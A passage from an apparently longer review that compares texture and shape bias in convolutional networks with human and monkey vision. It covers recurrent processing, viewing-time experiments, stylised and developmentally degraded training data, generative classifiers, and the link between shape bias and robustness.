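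In the earlier comparison of 12 CNNs with human texture categories, de Paolis and colleagues found that groups based on Gram matrices recovered at most about half of the available information. They also checked whether the networks that best model the brain agree most with people about texture, using Brain-Score, a standard collection of tests that compare networks with neural recordings and with behaviour in object recognition. Brain-Score did not predict this agreement, and the correlation for the part of the score based on IT was −0.10.

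With only 12 networks, the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.50, which rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. The networks were also closely related, with five ResNets and three DenseNets among them.

The grouping procedure may also have underestimated what the Gram matrices contain. It fixed how much each entry counted toward the distance between two pictures, whereas a classifier trained on the human labels could have given more weight to the useful entries. Even so, the experiment makes it risky to treat the Gram matrix as a definition of the texture people see. When studies use the matrix to create scrambled images, they match texture as a CNN represents it.

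### Reading out the arrangement

How can people perceive shape if the visual cortex has a texture-like code? Recognition depends on the responses in IT and also on how the rest of the brain uses them, which neuroscientists call the readout. Majaj and colleagues (2015) tested a simple version, a weighted sum of firing rates:

s(c) = Σ w(c, n) · y(n), summed over neurons n

Researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons in the monkey ventral stream and measured how well about 100 people recognised objects. They computed a score for each object by summing the firing rates of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex with learned weights. These scores accurately predicted human performance.

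A small example shows how much can depend on the weights. The example has a face with three parts, stacked vertically, and nine neurons, one for each part in each position. A neuron fires at a rate of 1 if its part is in its position and 0 otherwise. The readout for "face" gives a weight of 1 to the neurons for an eye at the top, a nose in the middle and a mouth at the bottom, and 0 to the others.

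| Order from top to bottom | Neurons shared with either other picture | Readout for "face" |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, nose, mouth | 0 | 3 |
| Nose, mouth, eye | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth, eye, nose | 0 | 0 |

All three response patterns are equally far apart, so the odd-one-out observer can only guess, but the weighted sum picks out the face. This could be why Jagadeesh and Gardner found no sign of the real object in the raw distances but made progress with weights chosen for each image. If the neurons registered only which parts were present, all three pictures would produce identical responses, and no later stage could distinguish them.

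The cortex must therefore preserve some information about position. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position…* (Kar, 2026) shows that IT does so for whole objects. The experiment used the motion aftereffect, an illusion in which watching movement shifts the apparent position of whatever appears next. The position decoded from IT shifted in the same way as the position people reported, although the image had not moved. Artificial networks also encoded position accurately but showed no such shift. However, knowing where an object is doesn't by itself show how its parts fit together.

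Real objects also move around the visual field, and a single weighted sum cannot pick out the right arrangement of parts at every position. Suppose the sum must reach a threshold whenever an eye is directly above a nose. If it does so for an eye in position 1 with a nose in position 2, and for an eye in position 3 with a nose in position 4, it must also do so for at least one wrong pair, either the eye in 1 with the nose in 4 or the eye in 3 with the nose in 2. The two wrong pairs have the same combined total as the two right pairs, so they cannot both fall below the threshold.

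One solution is to combine responses from different places before adding them up:

A(i, j, v) = Σ F(i, p) · F(j, p + v), summed over positions p

F(i, p) is the response to feature i at position p, and v is the required displacement, such as one step down. When v is zero, the expression is an entry of the Gram matrix. With other values of v, it measures how features are positioned relative to one another, regardless of where the object is. Networks can learn to use such relations, as the best transformers did on the anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. An ordinary ResNet-50 solved few of them, perhaps because it was trained to predict ImageNet labels, which seldom requires checking how parts are arranged.

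The brain can also read out visual features differently depending on the task. In the dissertation, Jagadeesh argues that attention is necessary to turn texture-like features into a form better suited to perceiving objects, and that people use different visual areas for different tasks. This selection may take time, and responses within the ventral stream also change over time. The posterior IT sites that Wang and Ponce recorded responded more to textures at first and favoured object features later.

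## What more time and more looks add

If Karpathy's comparison is right, a longer look at the sofa should correct the mistake. With more time, the brain can keep processing the same view, or the eyes can move to bring another region into sharp vision. If the viewer or the object moves, the motion also reveals three-dimensional form.

Experiments can partly separate the effects of more time and more looks by limiting how long a picture stays visible. People ordinarily move their eyes about once every 200 to 250 ms, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu et al., 2014). If people do better after 150 ms than after 50 ms, they have usually had more time with the same view. If they do better still after ten seconds, new looks may also have contributed. Longer viewing of a photograph does not add information about motion.

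### Images that take the cortex longer

In recurrent processing, later stages send signals back to earlier ones, or a stage feeds itself over time. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019, *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream…*) looked for signs of it by searching for images that monkeys recognise easily and a feedforward network does not, rather than guessing which images would require it.

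They tested 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes. Some showed computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds, some had hidden or missing parts, and some were ordinary photographs. Two monkeys and 88 people saw each picture for 100 ms and then chose between two objects. AlexNet made the same choices through linear classifiers trained on its second-to-last layer. The researchers scored performance as

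d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing scores 0. For someone equally good at recognising both objects, a d′ of 1.5 means about 77% correct and a d′ of 3 about 93%.

On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys outscored AlexNet by at least 1.5. On 149 "control" images, the two scored within 0.4 of each other. The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex and trained classifiers to identify the object from each 10 ms of activity. The classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys' own choices at a median of 115 ms after the picture appeared for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

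IT began responding to both groups of images at practically the same time, so the challenge images did not reach it any later. When the researchers equalised contrast and other simple properties, a delay of about 24 ms remained. The delay also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images without a task. If each processing stage takes 10 to 15 ms, a delay of 30 ms is long enough for at least two more stages.

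AlexNet's features predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% later on, when the answers to many challenge images emerged. This fits the idea that a feedforward network resembles the brain's first sweep and lacks the later processing. The timing doesn't show which circuit is responsible for that processing, which could come from a loop between IT and earlier areas, connections within IT, or signals from the prefrontal cortex. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* describes a follow-up study in monkeys that supports a role for the prefrontal cortex.

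If the delay reflects recurrent processing, a 200 ms glance already includes some of it, so a CNN's single pass corresponds to less than a glance. The experiment provides little evidence about texture, though, because Kar and colleagues did not vary it. They also saw no single property that set the challenge images apart, and object size and hidden parts predicted the delay only weakly.

### Masks, clutter and hidden parts

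If recognizing difficult images requires recurrent processing, a backward mask should impair recognition of those images most. Kar and colleagues showed monkeys each picture for 34 to 267 ms, immediately followed by a mask. At 67 ms, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 higher for control images than for challenge images. At 267 ms the difference had disappeared, as expected if the extra processing had finished before the mask appeared.

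Cluttered scenes show a similar pattern. Seijdel, Loke and colleagues, in *Recurrent processing during object recognition*, pasted objects onto backgrounds of varying complexity, made by randomising the phases of real scenes so that they offered no recognisable context. More complex backgrounds made the objects harder to recognise only when a mask followed. In EEG recordings, the object's category also became decodable later when the background was more complex. Rajaei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, similarly found that masking impaired recognition only when the object was partly hidden.

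*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared many such difficulties in one experiment. In it, 218 people saw objects from eight categories for 50 ms each, either intact or altered in one of 16 ways, including clutter, covering blobs and deleted parts. A mask lowered accuracy significantly in the eight hardest conditions but not in the other nine. Accuracy in those nine averaged more than 90%, so a small effect of masking would have been hard to detect.

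People appear to use feedback to recognise easy objects as well as difficult ones. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) notes that feedback can reach the area immediately below in as little as 10 ms, too soon for most masks to prevent it. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) cites evidence that recurrent activity contributes even when an object is in plain view.

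### How long people need for each photograph

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see a photograph to recognize the object in it. They used 4,771 pictures of 50 kinds of household object from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set of photographs that online workers were paid to take in their own homes. Each picture appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for ten seconds, followed by a mask. Participants then picked one of 50 names, with no time limit.

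Seven people saw each picture at each duration, which gave about 200,000 answers. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of the viewers named it correctly. Pictures that needed more time tended to show unusual examples of an object, poor lighting or partly hidden objects.

Both collections consist mostly of images that people find easy, and Mayo and colleagues estimate that these images account for nearly 90% of measured performance. This gives Karpathy's phrase "single glance" some support of a different kind, because the standard tests seldom require more than a glance. A network can score well on them without any counterpart to the processing that people use on harder images.

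The table shows the accuracy of several networks on pictures grouped by how long people needed to view them. CORnet-S is a recurrent network modelled on the ventral stream. The network in the last row learned from images with captions.

| Network (test pictures) | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 94.4% | 95.5% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 79.6% | 64.7% |
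| ResNet-50 (ObjectNet) | 80.3% | 79.7% | 62.9% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| CORnet-S (ObjectNet) | 75.2% | 71.5% | 53.6% | 45.1% | 36.8% | 20.3% |
| ResNet-50, far more training images (ObjectNet) | 94.0% | 89.4% | 83.8% | 72.0% | 52.9% | 47.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (ObjectNet) | 97.4% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 loses two thirds of its ObjectNet accuracy between the easiest and the hardest pictures. People in a laboratory version of the experiment recognised nearly all pictures when they had ten seconds. The ObjectNet figures are a cleaner test than the ImageNet ones, because the researchers adapted most of the networks to the 50 classes partly with ImageNet's validation photographs, which include the test pictures.

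Lack of time does not seem to be the only reason the networks fail on these pictures. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which let it process a picture over several steps, but it did worse than ResNet-50 throughout. The same ResNet-50 design did much better after training on far more images, and CLIP lost the least accuracy, although both classify a picture in one pass. Training can evidently give networks some of what people gain from more time.

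The ten-second group also mixes pictures that needed more processing with pictures that needed another look, because it is the only group that allowed eye movements. The differences between the shorter durations are therefore better evidence about processing a single view. Mayo and colleagues cropped every picture closely around its object, which removed most of the clutter and the need to search.

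### What the extra time may be for

Neuroscientists have proposed several operations that could use this time. The *General introduction* to Noor Seijdel's thesis on object recognition explains why some of them need feedback. The first sweep delivers a set of features to the higher areas, which may be enough for an isolated object but inconclusive in a cluttered scene. The brain must then work out which line segments belong together, and the early visual areas hold the most precise record of them.

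Contour grouping joins short edges into longer outlines. Suppose that each edge detector strengthens its neighbours on the same smooth line:

a(t + 1) = e + 2c · a(t)

Here a(t) is the detector's activity after t rounds, e is the input from the picture, and c is the support from each of two neighbours. In this example with invented numbers, c is 0.3 along the long, straight front of the sofa's seat, where neighbouring edges line up well, and 0.1 around a small rosette, where they bend sharply. With an input of 1 everywhere, both kinds of edge start with an activity of 1. After three rounds, the seat edge has risen to 2.18 and the rosette edge only to 1.25. This shows how a few rounds could make the sofa's outline stand out from hundreds of small contours in its print.

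Figure-ground separation divides an image into regions that belong to the object and regions that lie behind it. Maniquet and colleagues cite evidence that feedback from V4 to V1 contributes to this. For the sofa, it would assign the long outline to the furniture rather than the wall, and group everything inside it as one object. The leopard print would still be misleading because it is part of the figure, so separation helps only by making the outline of the whole region available for recognition.

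The brain could then check a hypothesis against both the object and its background. "Leopard" predicts a head, paws and a tail, while "sofa" predicts a level seat between two arms. If the two were equally likely to begin with and the clues were independent, the odds would be

leopard : sofa = L(print) × L(no head) × L(seat and arms)

where each L is the probability of that clue for a leopard divided by its probability for a sofa. Suppose the print favours the leopard by 100 to 1, the missing head favours the sofa by 20 to 1, and the seat and arms favour it by 50 to 1. The odds become 100 / (20 × 50), or 1 to 10, so the sofa wins with a probability of 91%. A living room in the background would raise this further.

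A sum of patch scores has trouble with the missing head because no single patch shows that the head is missing. The viewer can use this clue only if they know where the object ends and can tell that the head isn't hidden or outside the picture. They would therefore have to separate figure from ground before checking for the head, or do both together.

People could plausibly recognise the sofa through this sequence, but none of these experiments tested it on leopard-print furniture. People may not need the sequence, since they classified most cue-conflict images by shape after seeing them for 200 ms.

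Recognizing even ordinary objects may not require an explicit step that draws their boundaries. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020) compared people with networks of different depths on objects shown with no background, a fitting background or an unfitting one. Unfitting backgrounds harmed the shallow networks most. Hiding parts of the pictures showed that the background strongly influenced the shallow networks' answers but hardly affected those of the deeper ones, according to the thesis's *Summary and Discussion*. Training on objects cut out from their surroundings also helped the shallow networks more. The deeper networks had apparently learned to select the object's features without finding its outline.

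Seijdel suggests that the brain might separate objects from backgrounds in the same way, using recurrence in place of extra layers. That would be enough to recognise a cat among furniture but not the leopard-print sofa, because selecting the sofa's features also selects its rosettes.

### Recurrent networks and their unrolled copies

Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built a CNN whose layers feed their own output back into themselves. After every round it produces class probabilities, averaged over the rounds so far, and it stops when their entropy falls below a threshold:

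H = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k), summed over all classes k

Entropy is high when several classes remain likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Suppose the first round classified the sofa as jaguar with 70.5% probability, leopard with 26% and studio couch with 3.5%. The entropy would be about 1.03 bits, which is above a threshold of 0.5 bits, so the network would continue. If each of the next three rounds gave jaguar almost 100%, jaguar's average over the four rounds would be about 93%. The entropy would then be about 0.42 bits, and the network would stop.

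This lets one network trade speed for accuracy. A lower threshold makes it run longer and get more answers right, and at any threshold it runs more rounds on harder pictures. It reached 64.4% on ImageNet, compared with 62.7% for a deeper feedforward network with the same number of weights. But low entropy doesn't mean the answer is correct. If the network has learned that rosettes mean a big cat, more rounds may only raise its confidence in "jaguar".

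The obvious objection is that the loop adds nothing new in principle. Suppose a layer receives an input x through weights W and its own previous output through weights U, and g is the function that each unit applies to its total input. Three rounds give

h(1) = g(Wx)

h(2) = g(Wx + U · h(1))

h(3) = g(Wx + U · h(2))

An engineer can unroll the loop by building h(1), h(2) and h(3) as three successive layers of a feedforward network, with connections that carry Wx to each. The unrolled network computes the same function. If its layers are given different weights, it can also compute functions that the original loop cannot.

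van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, accept this but reply that the two networks differ in practice. A loop reuses the same connections, whereas the unrolled copy needs a new set for every round. Spoerer's recurrent network has 28.9 million weights, and its unrolled version with separate weights has 212.7 million. Some loops would become too large for a brain or a computer if unrolled. A recurrent network can also stop early on an easy picture or continue with a difficult one, but an ordinary feedforward network has a fixed depth. The saving depends on the task, because a loop helps only if repeating the same operation is useful.

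Evidence from brains and networks supports parts of both positions. Kar and colleagues found that deeper feedforward networks failed on fewer images than AlexNet and predicted late IT responses better, by 5.8 percentage points. A shallow recurrent network also predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did. The researchers suggest that adding layers partly imitates what the brain does with recurrent connections.

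Spoerer and colleagues compared networks with the reaction times of twenty people who decided whether objects in 96 photographs were animate or inanimate. The time the recurrent network took to reach its threshold predicted people's reaction times better than the unrolled version did, although the unrolled version classified ImageNet more accurately. The photographs showed isolated objects on a grey background, so the result may not apply to cluttered scenes.

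Maniquet and colleagues found no such advantage in accuracy. They tested 15 networks on the altered pictures they had shown to people. Larger networks did better, especially on the hard alterations, but recurrence made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for size. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones confused categories in ways that were less like people's. Fifteen networks are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the recurrent ones ran for only five rounds.

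A sufficiently deep feedforward network can compute anything that a recurrent network computes in a fixed number of steps. A lack of feedback therefore cannot by itself explain why a CNN relies on local features, such as the print on a leopard-print sofa, though recurrence may help a network relate the parts of an object more efficiently.

### More looks and more of the scene

In the experiments described so far in this section, people, monkeys or networks categorised one object, which is only part of scene understanding. The studies with cluttered backgrounds also test whether a viewer can pick out an object from its surroundings, but a correct answer still requires only the object's category. None of these tests requires the viewer to notice how objects are arranged, such as whether a sofa stands in front of a lamp or behind it.

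Eye movements are especially useful for such questions. A person three metres from a two-metre sofa sees it about 37 degrees wide, but the sharpest part of vision covers only about 2 degrees, or roughly 10 cm of fabric at that distance. One look could land on a few rosettes, and the next on an armrest or a wooden leg. An ordinary CNN receives the whole photograph at the same sharpness, so in this respect its single pass captures more detail than a human glance. It doesn't select parts of the image to re-examine, though some newer vision-language models can.

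*Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) describes experiments that come closer to testing scene understanding. They used 277 photographs, some showing social interactions and complex behaviour. In one experiment, people explored each scene freely and pressed a key as soon as they understood it. In the other, the picture disappeared after two or four eye movements, and people described what they had seen. The researchers judged each description by its similarity to descriptions by five assistants who had unlimited time.

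Asking for a description tests more than object naming, because a description can include actions and relations. But comparing two eye movements with four doesn't fully separate the benefit of new looks from that of longer processing, because four take more time. The researchers would also need to test people who keep their eyes still for the same length of time.

### Motion and solid form

Motion provides information that no amount of looking at a photograph can. When a person steps sideways at speed v without turning the eyes, a point straight ahead at distance Z shifts across the view at an angular speed of

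ω = v / Z

If a viewer moves sideways at half a metre per second, the front edge of a sofa seat two metres away shifts across the view at about 14 degrees per second, and a backrest 2.8 metres away shifts at about 10. The difference shows that the seat is in front of the backrest, whatever pattern covers them. Rosettes even help, because they provide many points to track. On a flat poster of the same sofa, the seat and backrest would move together.

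Turning the eyes adds further motion to the whole view, so the brain must separate the effects of rotation from those of distance. *Flexible computation of object motion and depth based on viewing geometry* (2025) reports that people do this using the pattern of movement across the surrounding scene. Its experiments tested judgements of movement and depth, so they show that the information is available but not that people use it to recognise objects.

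Some people attribute the human preference for shape to motion. Human vision evolved, and develops in each child, in a moving, three-dimensional world, while a network trained on ImageNet receives unrelated still images. Motion makes an object's boundary and solid form easier to extract, and training tends to favour cues that are easy to extract. If this explanation is right, networks trained on video should rely on shape more than networks trained on stills.

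The argument has to be about how people learned or evolved to use shape, because they classify cue-conflict images by shape even though the images are still. It also holds only if training on video favors shape, which depends on the training task. For example, a walking leopard's outline changes with every step while its spots stay much the same, so a network that only had to match one frame with the next could do so by following the spots.

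## Training networks to use shape, and what it gains

Researchers can change almost anything about how a network learns, whereas they cannot raise a child on still photographs to find out whether motion teaches people to use shape. Each change that raises a network's shape bias also tests an explanation for texture bias. Swapping the textures in the training photographs tests Karpathy's claim that the data encourage texture bias. Degrading the first photographs a network is trained on tests whether early experience has a lasting effect. Training a network to model whole images, instead of only labelling them, tests the influence of the training objective.

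### Replacing textures with paintings

Karpathy's quick hack was to add leopard-textured objects of other classes to the training set. Geirhos and colleagues applied the same idea to every class at once. Their Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph keeps its label but takes on the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One leopard might have thick brushstrokes and the next a pattern of pale dots, so texture no longer helps to predict the class.

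The style transfer behind the cue-conflict images would take far too long for more than a million photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues used a faster method called AdaIN. It passes the photograph and the painting through a network and changes the photograph's responses:

F′(k, p) = σ(painting) · [F(k, p) − μ(photograph)] / σ(photograph) + μ(painting)

Here F(k, p) is the response of filter k at position p in the photograph, and μ and σ are that filter's mean and standard deviation over all positions in each picture. Suppose a filter's responses at four positions in the photograph are 1, 3, 1 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If its mean for the painting is 10 and its standard deviation is 2, the new responses are 8, 12, 8 and 12. The filter still responds most strongly in the same places, which preserves much of the photograph's layout, but the mean and standard deviation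 of its responses now match the painting's. Another network turns the new responses into a picture.

The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct class was among the top five guesses. The BagNet results show how much of the task can be done with local evidence alone.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on photographs |
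|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

ResNet-50 learned features from stylised images that also worked well on photographs, whereas the features it learned from photographs were nearly useless on stylised images. Training on stylised images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Because only the training images changed, this strongly supports Karpathy's explanation and counts against Khurshudov's view that small filters would keep producing such errors whatever the training set contained.

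In the BagNet tests, patches 9 pixels wide were almost useless for classifying stylised images, so stylising destroys fine texture. But BagNet-33 still classified nearly half the images correctly, which suggests that pieces of contour survive within its 33-pixel patches. ResNet-50's lead over BagNet-33 grew from 6.5 points on ordinary images to 30.1 on stylised ones, so features larger than 33 pixels matter much more there. These features need not be global shape, and networks trained on stylised images showed little or no improvement in using global shape on the anagram test of Doshi and colleagues.

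Training only on stylised images made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its top guess was right for 60.2% of them, compared with 76.1% for the usual ResNet-50. Training on both sets together and then briefly on photographs alone raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the usual network's. The resulting network was also a better starting point for object detection, in which a program must draw a box around each object. It scored 75.1 on the Pascal VOC test, compared with 70.7 for the usual network. Geirhos and colleagues think shape helps here because the boxes follow the objects' outlines. However, the network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, no better than the usual one, so a strong preference for shape was not enough to produce the gain.

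### Imitating an infant's eyesight

A newborn sees a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and some aspects of vision keep improving into adulthood. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) compiled measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and altered training photographs to match sight at each age. Each pass through the training set represented one to four months of life, depending on the version. The researchers tested every network on sharp, full-colour pictures.

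Visual acuity determined how much the program blurred a picture:

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels, w is the width of the picture, and x is acuity as an eye chart measures it, with 20/20 as normal adult vision. For a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and 20/20 gives 0.3. To imitate colour vision, the program mixed each picture with a grey copy of itself:

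I(t) = [1 − S(t)] · I(grey) + S(t) · I(colour)

Colour sensitivity S(t) rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adults. To simulate contrast sensitivity, the program split the picture into waves, much as Loschky and Larson did, and deleted every wave too weak for a viewer of the simulated age to detect. The cutoff was a small fraction of the strongest wave's power, and it fell to zero as contrast sensitivity matured.

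Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s in this way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The version that matured fastest raised shape bias from 34% to 70%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose, from 63.0% to 65.0%. A balanced version reached 83% shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version that matured slowest reached 90%. Shape bias also rose substantially in eight other designs, including vision transformers. The gain in accuracy shows that raising shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy when the design is fixed. The trade-off may be milder on ecoset than on ImageNet because ecoset's categories are broad, so telling them apart requires less of the fine detail that separates dog breeds.

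The researchers also trained networks with each combination of blur, colour and contrast changes. Blur alone raised shape bias only from 34% to 41%, and blur with colour reached 44%. Contrast alone reached 73%, close to the 85% from all three together. The researchers' explanation is that strong waves mostly carry an object's large structure, while weak ones look like texture even when they are coarse, so removing weak waves takes away texture that blur would leave. But contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast-only network trained on degraded pictures for longer. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the type of degradation from that of its duration.

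The order of the stages mattered too. A network that received the same mixture of alterations in random order gave fewer shape answers than the one trained in order of age, so variety alone doesn't account for the whole effect. The two-cue example of leopards and sofas suggests a plausible reason. If a network already classifies most pictures by shape when texture appears, it has little error left to correct, so further training does little to make it learn texture.

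This training also helped on a test without style transfer. The test has 6,874 pictures of scenes, each arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, a network trained on style-transferred pictures in 14.3%, and the slowest-maturing network in 36.2%. The last result is better evidence that a network uses global shape than a high score on cue-conflict images, though the network still missed most of the shapes.

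### Classifying with an image generator

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, which means that they estimate p(y | x), the probability of class y given picture x. They can ignore anything in the picture that they don't need for this. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x | y), how probable the picture would be if it belonged to class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

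If all classes are equally common, the answer is the class that makes the picture most probable.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains why generative training might reduce a network's reliance on texture. A discriminative network learns little more once a shortcut works, but a generative network must account for the whole picture. Its error on a picture of a leopard stays high until it can model the head, legs and tail as well as the spots.

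Image generators that work from text prompts can serve as classifiers without further training. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They added noise to a test picture and had the generator restore it once for each class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". The class with the smallest average error won:

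error(y) = average of w(t) · |x − x̂(y, t)|², over many samples of noise

The restored picture is x̂(y, t), and w(t) gives more weight to low noise levels t. For the leopard-print sofa, a generator prompted with "leopard" might restore the spots well but would probably distort the seat and arms. A diffusion classifier in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reached 79.1% accuracy on *ImageNet*. The method is slow because it needs many restorations for every class.

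On the cue-conflict images, Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, which generates pictures piece by piece and computes p(x | y) directly, reached 92%. Individual people range from 92% to 99%. No earlier network had scored this high, but the generators also differed from ordinary classifiers in their training data, their size and how the test pictures were processed.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise mattered, because it hides fine texture before it hides large forms. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with the same type of noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test pictures as well raised it to 78%. Despite the higher shape bias, that network's accuracy at recognising objects in 17 sets of altered images fell from 56% to 43%.

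Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point to a simpler cause of the Imagen classifier's shape bias. The classifier shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. When the researchers shrank pictures to this size and enlarged them again before giving them to a version of CLIP, a discriminative network trained on captioned pictures, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. A Gaussian blur instead raised it to 96%, the human average, and made the network's errors more like people's than Imagen's were. Neither change involved retraining.

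Shrinking the pictures explains much of Imagen's result but poorly explains the others, because Stable Diffusion worked with pictures 512 pixels wide and Parti with ones 256 pixels wide. The wording of the prompts may have contributed. Jaini and colleagues gave each generator one prompt per class, and CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one prompt but 57% when they averaged over 80 prompts.

### Changing only the objective

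Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided these differences by training the same network with different mixtures of the two objectives. An ordinary classifier uses only the proportions that softmax produces. Their method also treats the total that softmax divides by as a measure of how probable the picture is:

p(x) ∝ Σ exp(s(y)), summed over all classes y

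The same scores therefore give both p(y | x) and p(x), and training tries to increase

a · c · log p(x) + (1 − a) · log p(y | x)

The constant a sets the weight of the generative part, and c keeps the generative and classification parts on a similar scale. The network is an ordinary classifier when a = 0 and only models images when a = 1.

Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, to about 70% in the best mixtures. The researchers don't consider the purely generative network's score reliable, because that network never learned to predict class labels. All the networks received the same pictures in the same compressed form, so neither blur nor extra data can explain the trend. The objective itself evidently affects shape bias, and by more than Hermann and colleagues found when they compared several ways of training without labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that local texture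 is often enough to predict a label, but that assessing whether a whole picture is probable requires information about how its parts fit together.

The researchers compared the networks with people on six tests, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures and the parts of an image that matter for recognition. On every test, the networks that best matched people were trained on a mixture of modelling pictures and classifying them, with *a* between about 0.3 and 0.8. Too much weight on modelling pictures weakened the distinctions between classes. The weaker distinctions also make the rise in shape bias harder to interpret, because the rise may partly reflect fewer texture answers.

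### Does shape bias make networks robust?

A robust network keeps most of its accuracy when noise, blur or bad weather degrades a picture. Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape bias makes a network more robust, because rain or noise easily disrupts texture but leaves an object's shape fairly stable. As evidence, they reported that the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images outperformed the ordinary one on every distortion they tried except blur, on which it did worse, although it had trained on none of them. Training on both photographs and stylised images also lowered the error on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions, from 76.7 to 69.3 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100.

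But stylised training both makes texture useless for predicting the class and greatly increases the variety of the pictures. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects with edge maps, white-on-black drawings of a photograph's contours that remove texture without adding variety of style. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one type of altered picture and then on a mixture of altered pictures and photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The shape bias in the table is calculated from the numbers of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images.

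| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

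Training on edge maps quadrupled the network's shape answers but made it slightly less robust. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the five with altered training. Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one. It did give more shape answers, but it was not more shape-biased by the usual ratio. Robustness didn't rise with shape bias by either measure. It was highest when the training pictures still looked like photographs but varied widely in style. The researchers conclude that this variety produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as paintings.

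They also found that an ordinary network needs little change to become more robust. Most modern CNNs rescale and shift each filter's responses between layers. Retraining only these adjustments on blurred pictures raised accuracy on such pictures from 43% to 77%. Doing the same with stylised images doubled the number of shape answers. The filters didn't change, so the network must already have had useful features but given them too little weight. Hermann and colleagues found the same when they decoded shape from its later layers.

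Broader comparisons also don't show a general benefit. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) tested ResNet-50s trained with 39 different alterations. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on pictures in unusual styles, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on noisy or otherwise degraded ones. Part of the improvement follows by definition, because the pictures in unusual styles include the cue-conflict images, on which only the shape counts as correct.

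Among the 48 ResNet-50s in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, neither shape bias nor texture bias predicted performance across corruptions, sketches and adversarial attacks. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the network with the strongest texture bias scored 10.4 points below another network whose texture bias was almost as strong.

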